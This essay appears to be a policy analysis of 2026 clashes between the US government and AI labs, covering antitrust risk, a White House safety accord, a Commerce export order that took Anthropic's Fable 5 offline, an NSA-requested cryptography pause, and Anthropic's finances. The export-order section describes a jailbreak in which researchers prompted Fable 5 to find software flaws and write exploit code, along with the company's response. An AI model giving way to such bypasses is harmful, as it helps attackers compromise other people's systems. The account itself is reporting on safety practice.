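Each lab does better by dropping the limit whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 10, although each would get 16 if both kept it. If each lab valued the limit at more than 10, it would do better keeping it as long as the other lab kept it too, so each would need only an assurance that the other would. A lab may also refuse because it could not bear to take part itself, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's refusal in February looks like this, since xAI and OpenAI were available to replace it.

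Labs have more reason to hold out if they expect to face the demand every year. Suppose a lab earns 16 a year while it and its rival both keep the limit. If it undercuts the rival, it earns 20 that year but 10 a year afterward, because the rival stops holding out too. The lab does better by keeping the limit if it values each year's income at 40% or more of the previous year's. With four labs sharing the business, the threshold rises to 60%, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking all of it. Secrecy makes holding out harder still, because a lab can't respond to a concession it doesn't know about.

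A binding agreement would give the labs the assurance they lack, but American antitrust law makes one legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors jointly refuse to serve a customer. Companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damage they caused.

Two Supreme Court cases are close to the labs' situation. In 1983 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay, and the city gave in within weeks. The Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. In 1978 it had rejected an engineers' society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, ruling that competitors could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition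 itself was dangerous.

Labs would have some defense for jointly refusing to help with mass surveillance. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its aims were political, and the labs' refusal would also have a political aim. But the labs would be boycotting their own customer, as the Washington lawyers did, and a judge might see the refusal as an attempt to dictate contract terms.

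On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

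The subscribers suing the AI labs may struggle in court. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by telephone and internet subscribers because they had alleged only that the phone companies behaved alike, without facts that suggested an agreement. Still, the current suit gives every lab's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a Pentagon clause with a rival.

Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow down alone, but it has accepted some delay by itself. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about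 8% in early trading that day (Parekh 2026, *AI*), which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Government shares in companies

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake worth about $42.6 billion, implying a company value of $852 billion. By late September it was reportedly raising money at a value of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At that value, the stake would be worth about $70 billion.

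The nearest American precedent is Intel, the chip maker. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his investments in China. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from subsidies that the previous administration had awarded but not yet paid, so Intel gave up shares for funds it had already expected to receive. Tan kept his job and Trump began to praise him.

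The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. At Intel, the government promised to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it got a single "golden share" in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A 1% stake similarly gives Chinese officials a say in ByteDance.

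A small government stake gives a lab little financial protection. If the government did $100 billion of damage to a lab in which it owned 5%, it would lose $5 billion. A defence secretary who wanted a limit removed would hardly notice the loss, particularly as it would not come out of his budget. The stake could also drive away customers. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76% of its revenue in 2024. A lab that lost foreign customers would depend more on Washington.

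The danger for the other labs is that a government with a stake in OpenAI would profit when OpenAI won their customers. They might then feel pressure to offer stakes too. If they all did, the government would own a share of every lab and OpenAI would have no advantage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

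- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and guard against it hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding".

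On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the government's task force.

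Anthropic gave up little by signing, because its own policy is already stricter in several respects. The accord could help Anthropic by bringing competitors closer to its practices. But the four layers concern how labs control their models and do not restrict what the military does with them, so OpenAI and Anthropic can both comply even if they disagree about the Pentagon's contracts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, because only Congress can grant an exemption. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

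### Amodei's proposal for legal limits

Competitors who jointly lobby Congress for a law have strong legal protection, even if the law would restrict competition. Labs can therefore use legislation to get assurances about one another that they could not safely get from a private agreement. Amodei had already argued in June that political institutions move too slowly for AI (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

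Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The law would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The shorter wait suggests how long Amodei thinks his company can hold back while its rivals remain free to go faster. He also wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal law.

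In October, Anthropic reportedly showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against an advanced model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Critics called the draft autocratic and accused it of letting companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

The two proposals are compatible, since one would bind the labs and the other would limit what officials may do to them. A company that cannot rely on a government's promises has reason to want both written into law, where a judge can enforce them. As reported, neither proposal would protect a usage restriction in a military contract, the limit that Anthropic lost business over. Both would also need support in Congress, and Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress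 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### Whether cooperation buys influence

OpenAI describes its contract as a way to set better terms for everyone, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. Amodei has a similar theory, the "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a careful practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement offers some support for the theory. The company adopted Anthropic's two limits, added a third and said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. Two months later Google accepted looser terms, as the game of undercutting would predict.

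Donations are another route to influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The pact that followed left the companies to police themselves. But Trump had opposed new AI rules all along, so it is hard to tell whether the money changed anything.

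Persuading the government to do something it did not want to do would be better evidence of a friendly lab's influence. OpenAI tried this on 28 February, when it said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, having already asked officials to try to settle the dispute. Hegseth signed the designation three days later. The additional surveillance language is OpenAI's clearest success, but the Pentagon gave up little by accepting it, since officials had said they had no plans for such surveillance.

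I think this record shows that the government listens to cooperative labs on matters it does not feel strongly about, but that their cooperation makes every lab easier to replace.

The updated directive on autonomous weapons will be a harder test. If Hegseth relaxes the rules on human control, OpenAI will have to decide whether to hold him to the 2023 version, knowing that Google and xAI already supply the same classified networks.

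## Orders and requests to hold AI back: the June 2026 shutdown and the cryptography pause

The same government that punished Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude has also asked AI labs for more restraint than they had chosen. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline with a letter to one company. By November, according to Reuters, three labs had stopped AI research on breaking encryption because the NSA, which cracks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked them to. The reports mention no formal order.

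### The letter of 12 June

In April, Anthropic judged Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, too dangerous for general release and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a version to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June alongside the restricted Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Fable 5 uses classifiers to block apparent hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

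At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.

Export controls usually work through published rules about goods, destinations and buyers, but Lutnick used a quicker method, an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can use one to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Nvidia learned this way in 2022 that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. The bureau doesn't have to publish a rule first or hear the company's side. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July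 that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The ban covered foreigners both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The ban did not apply to citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. Many requests also reach its models through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not know who is typing. It therefore switched off both models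 for everyone.

*The Off Switch*, a commentary by another law firm, Chamberlain Hrdlicka, notes the irony that a lab that had collected more personal data could have obeyed at a much lower cost. Asking every customer for a passport would make the next such order easier to obey and less painful for the government to issue.

### What Anthropic disputed

Lutnick gave no details of the danger, and his letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. The method came from researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main investors and sells access to its models. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

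Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When its staff ran the same tests on weaker models, several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model they tried could write the exploit code. If that is right, the ban on foreigners kept very little from China.

The company also distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks entirely, so recalling a model for each one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute.

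One official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government had some reason to act fast on incomplete evidence, because it could not know within hours of learning about a bypass whether the bypass was narrow. A model that helped thousands of strangers hack would also do damage that no later order could undo. This justifies a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks, since Anthropic could show quite early what other models did with the same prompts.

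### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreigners and named no military use.

The ban on foreigners inside the United States has a bigger problem, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Employees who work directly with the weights do receive the technology, so the restriction on them had a firmer basis.

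Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers.

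Anthropic did not take these arguments to court, as far as is publicly known, but a customer did. Legion LegalTech, which makes legal software, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation, but a second lawsuit was unattractive. Its first injunction, in March, came 17 days after it filed, and the export controls ended after 18 days, so an equally quick win would have saved almost no time. Winning was also less likely, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the general law used to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would have been left with constitutional claims or the argument that Lutnick had exceeded his powers altogether. Judge Lin had inferred retaliation partly from angry posts by Trump and Hegseth, and a dry letter citing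 regulations offers much less evidence of that sort. The company also could not safely ignore the order while it sued, because wilfully breaking export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### How the order ended

The shutdown hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave the government a reason to settle. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, members of Congress called the government's action a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

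Lutnick gave way in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for a small group of known users. *Fable's return and fallout* reported that his letter mentioned "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for assessing models. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

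Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose original protections its own specialists rated highly.

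Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release;
- staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had done voluntarily for almost two years, and the company wanted shared testing standards anyway. It did not have to drop any usage restrictions. But the commitments to test and share information outlast the order, and Lutnick could send another letter. The law firm Spencer Fane aptly titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

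OpenAI avoided this sequence. The administration asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported when the controls on Anthropic ended, and OpenAI did so without receiving a letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for the government and labs to cooperate on releases. After 12 June, every lab knew how quickly the government could remove a model it had not approved. OpenAI's shareholders could reasonably prefer a small launch to a large one that the government might abruptly stop.

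### The request to stop code-breaking research

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but existing machines would take far too long to recover them from the product. If somebody finds a shortcut, a software patch can't fix this, and everyone has to switch to encryption based on a different problem. Governments had already planned such a switch, to "post-quantum" standards, because future quantum computers could break the current systems.

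Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks between the labs and the administration began in the summer. The labs had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

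The New York Times first reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters named Google as well three days later (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). The week's conflicting warnings rattled financial markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the labs then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

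| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Labs and the administration begin private talks |
| October | Anthropic puts its code-breaking research on hold, according to one Reuters source |
| November | Google brings its cryptography research almost to a standstill, according to Reuters |
| 30 November | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI; Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which outside experts call impractical |
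| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to stronger encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the NSA's request |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters and Axios publish differing accounts of who paused |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing down technology |

In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi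 Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The accounts of 6 December differ on how far the labs complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was "unclear if all did". Reuters gave names and months, which makes its version easier to check. But its sources also relayed researchers' frustration with the pause, and people who dislike a measure may overstate how complete it is.

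Both accounts could be roughly right. If a small team at each lab kept working with the NSA while everyone else stopped, one person could call that a standstill and another could say the research went on. The joint statement describes testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as the companies' current practice, which suggests that some work continued. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the agency said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". That comment does not settle the matter, because an official could honestly say it after asking for a pause in one narrow field.

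### Why a request was enough

The labs shared much of the NSA's worry, because they had reported the weaknesses to the government themselves and an attack that leaked before the world had changed its encryption would expose their own systems too. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Sharing a worry does not make a lab stop, though, if it expects its rivals to carry on. A request from the government to all of them can change that expectation. Suppose a lab thinks a pause by everyone would be worth 5 to it and cost 2 in lost progress. If a rival continues, the lab that pauses loses 10 and prevents nothing. With *q* as the chance that all its rivals pause, the expected value of pausing is

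3*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 13*q* − 10

This is positive only when *q* is above about 77%, so a lab that puts the chance at 50% keeps working. If it learns that the NSA has asked the other labs too, it may raise its estimate to 90% and stop, although nobody has threatened it. Antitrust law made it hard for the labs to give each other this assurance directly.

Fear of a penalty for refusing lowers the value of *q* at which a lab should pause. If the lab expects to lose 6 by refusing, it does better by pausing whenever *q* is above about 31%. The labs had recent reasons to expect a penalty. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could act against one company within hours, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was gentler in his statement of 5 December, saying the companies had to act responsibly "as they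 committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord is voluntary, but Clayton used it to ask for cooperation in a dispute about mathematics.

Secrecy also helped the NSA, because no customer, academic cryptographer or member of Congress could object to the pause while the talks were private. Yahoo had to keep quiet about its surveillance case in 2008 because of the secret court, but the labs appear to have chosen silence. They had a good reason, since attackers who learn that a weakness exists know it is worth searching for. But the labs kept quiet about the government's request as well as the mathematics, and the request could have been public without helping attackers.

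The NSA has tried relying on voluntary restraint by researchers before. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication, and some did. A professor who declined risked little, but an AI lab has licences, contracts and large launches that the government can disrupt.

### Secret reviews and clearance rules

Encryption may be only one part of this quiet supervision. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or labs, say how many there were, or explain what legal power officials used. The models could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

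The claim is plausible because Anthropic promised in June to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, and "is informed" letters are confidential. The press obtained the June letter within four days, after a very large number of users had lost a product. If the government sent such a letter about a model that nobody outside the lab had used, the public would have no outage to notice. The lab might then announce that it was delaying the model out of caution when officials had in fact objected to it. No evidence suggests that this explains any particular delay, but outsiders can no longer assume that every announced delay is the lab's own choice.

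The NSA now wants firmer rules for cryptography. Reuters reported that the agency has shared proposals with the companies to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government rarely uses clearances to restrict theoretical science, and doing so here would be the toughest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when Washington tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption.

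The proposals go well beyond a short pause. Labs employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to American colleagues. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results. Seeing results first also suits a codebreaking agency, because it can use a weakness others don't know about for spying until someone fixes it.

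The rules could also interfere with a lab's safety policy. To know whether a model is safe to release, a lab has to test what it can do, and those tests now have to cover code-breaking. If only a few cleared employees may run the code-breaking tests, most of the lab's safety staff would have to take the results on trust.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The calculation above has the same weakness if the lab counts Chinese developers among its rivals, since the NSA could not ask them to stop. One of the sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds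 of the lead. Soghoian's point is weaker against a pause of a few months, which may be long enough for banks and websites to protect their most sensitive systems.

### Agreement or submission

A lab that holds back at the government's request may have been persuaded, or it may have lost some control over its own safety policy. Neither its compliance nor friendly statements from its executives show which. Altman said on a podcast on 6 December that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to make such decisions about encryption. But he was talking about who should decide, and he could accept the government's authority while thinking its decision mistaken.

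A lab's behavior after the pressure ends is more informative. Anthropic complied with the order while saying throughout that it was unjustified, and it put Fable 5 back on sale the day after Lutnick lifted the controls. It kept the new classifier but said it would work on reducing the false alarms.

OpenAI's motives are harder to determine. In September it said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, because the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The government had asked for something similar with GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have come to think that staged releases are sensible, and its own published thresholds pointed that way. Or it may have learned what officials would ask for and done it before they asked. Internal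 plans from before the GPT-5.6 request would help distinguish these explanations if they already included a staged release.

The order of events in the cryptography pause suggests that the labs agreed with the government about secrecy and disclosure but were reluctant to pause. They reported their findings without any known demand, so they evidently thought the government should know. If the press accounts are right, they continued the research until the NSA asked them to stop, and two of them then publicly endorsed the argument against slowing such work.

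The disagreement between Reuters and Axios therefore affects how to interpret the pause, as well as the record of who stopped when. If one lab declined and suffered nothing, the labs that paused probably could have declined too, so their restraint is some evidence of their own judgement. If a lab declined and then had trouble getting a model approved, their restraint is much weaker evidence. The clearance rules may produce clearer evidence, because the labs would lose staff and control over their own testing, and a lab that agreed only with a temporary pause would have reason to resist them.

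Private records would be better still, like the emails and memos that emerged in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's measures. The cryptography talks have not led to any known lawsuit that would reveal similar documents, and the public waited more than six years to see those in Yahoo's case.

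## What a lab and the government would each lose in a break

How freely a lab complies with a government depends on what it would lose by refusing, which outsiders usually have to guess. Anthropic had to disclose much of this in late 2026, because companies must publish a prospectus describing their finances and risks before selling shares to the American public.

### Anthropic's money and its promises

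The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, so the agreement was at most about 0.15% of sales. Anthropic also sells to other agencies and to defence contractors, and it told a court that the full set of government measures could cost it billions. Its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, while the designation kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

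Anthropic also has a large reserve. In the first half of the year, its operations generated $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who were also selling.

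If a government campaign drove away half of Anthropic's business overnight, its quarterly revenue would fall to $8.5 billion. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If the other $15.5 billion in costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose $7 billion a quarter, and its September reserve would last about five years.

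That sum assumes costs stay the same, but Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put its commitments at $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for computing. That averages about $45 billion a year, almost twice its rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have to pay much of it even if it didn't use the machines. Its customers have made few such promises, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A government can therefore do Anthropic much more harm by frightening its customers than by cancelling its own contracts.

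Anthropic warned investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, regardless of how the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that the Commerce Department could repeat the June export order (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Other risks it named include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in contracts and visa decisions, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

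Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the list is poor evidence of what Anthropic expects. Its statement that it would keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy is more informative, since it could easily have promised investors that it would stop. Investors who could read all this paid $83 a share. This price was above the company's proposed range and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). They evidently thought a ruinous attack was unlikely, but the price does not show that Anthropic could survive one.

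### What the government would lose

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 by the first official estimate, and business investment grew at 12.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the growth estimate was later revised to 4.3%. In August, *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributed about a third of growth to AI. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*).

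Such figures overstate how much a collapse in AI investment would subtract from growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians deduct imports, and the United States imports most of the chips and computers in its new data centres. The economist Menzie Chinn found in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. If the investment stopped, those imports would stop too. Chinn cautions that this is an accounting comparison, since data centres and power stations also employ American builders.

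The stock market is probably a more serious exposure. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, and thinks the economy is vulnerable if an AI bubble bursts. He also says that data centres take construction workers from other projects and that house building is shrinking. Most commentators blame AI borrowing and spending for most of the one-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government debt over the past year, though Baker is not sure they are right. A crash would hurt shareholders within days, while home buyers and the Treasury might gain from cheaper borrowing later.

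This gives the industry structural power, but not each individual lab. If the government drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, the data centres would serve OpenAI instead. The exception is a lab so large that its failure would damage its suppliers. Amazon, Google and others expect hundreds of billions of dollars from Anthropic, so officials can punish it without doing much damage elsewhere only as long as it keeps paying them.

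Losing one lab would also hurt users much less than losing all of them. Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots, and most could switch to a competitor's in minutes. Large organisations take longer. The Pentagon's AI portal, meant for about three million military and civilian staff, first offered Google's Gemini and by the end of August had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 11 September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported on 6 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon missed its deadline because contractors had built Claude into several systems, including Maven.

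The Pentagon took about seven months to switch suppliers. If advanced AI models are worth 100 units a year to it, and it got only half the benefit during the switch, it would have a one-time loss of 100 × ½ × 7/12, or about 29 units. If every lab refused to supply it, it would lose close to 100 units every year, less whatever it could get from older models and ones that anyone can download. The government loses more from a break with one lab when that lab has something rivals can't match, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests.

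### Pressure through suppliers and partners

Officials can pressure a lab indirectly, through the companies that supply its computing. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for computing, and all four companies or their parents do business with the government. Hegseth's February order to military contractors used such ties openly and had no statutory basis. If officials instead hinted quietly about future contracts, a judge would have much less to strike down.

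SpaceX is the most exposed of these links. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, and its AI business competes with Anthropic by selling Grok to the Pentagon. SpaceX could end the deal without breaking any law or contract, and Anthropic would then have to replace computing worth $3.75 billion a quarter. In the third quarter Anthropic was already paying well over the usual price for $5 billion of short-term computing. But SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year, which is a lot to give up for a favour from officials.

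*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading lab, describes several more ways to put pressure on a lab. The table lists them along with pressure applied through cloud companies and investors.

| Route | What officials could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Link their federal contracts to how they treat the lab | They would lose the lab's payments |
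| Chips | Press suppliers to serve other labs first, or set tariffs that favour one type of chip | Chip orders take months or years |
| Power and permits | Delay grid connections, or tighten the rules for private gas turbines | Many decisions belong to state and local officials |
| Visas | Slow renewals, or require security clearances and exempt favoured labs | Researchers may go abroad |
| Investors | Threaten a shareholder's other government business | The shareholder may have no vote |

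Anthropic strongly limits its investors' control. Its large business partners mostly hold nonvoting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Even if the government persuaded Amazon and Google to oppose a usage restriction, they could not vote to drop it, though they could still use their position as suppliers to pressure Anthropic.

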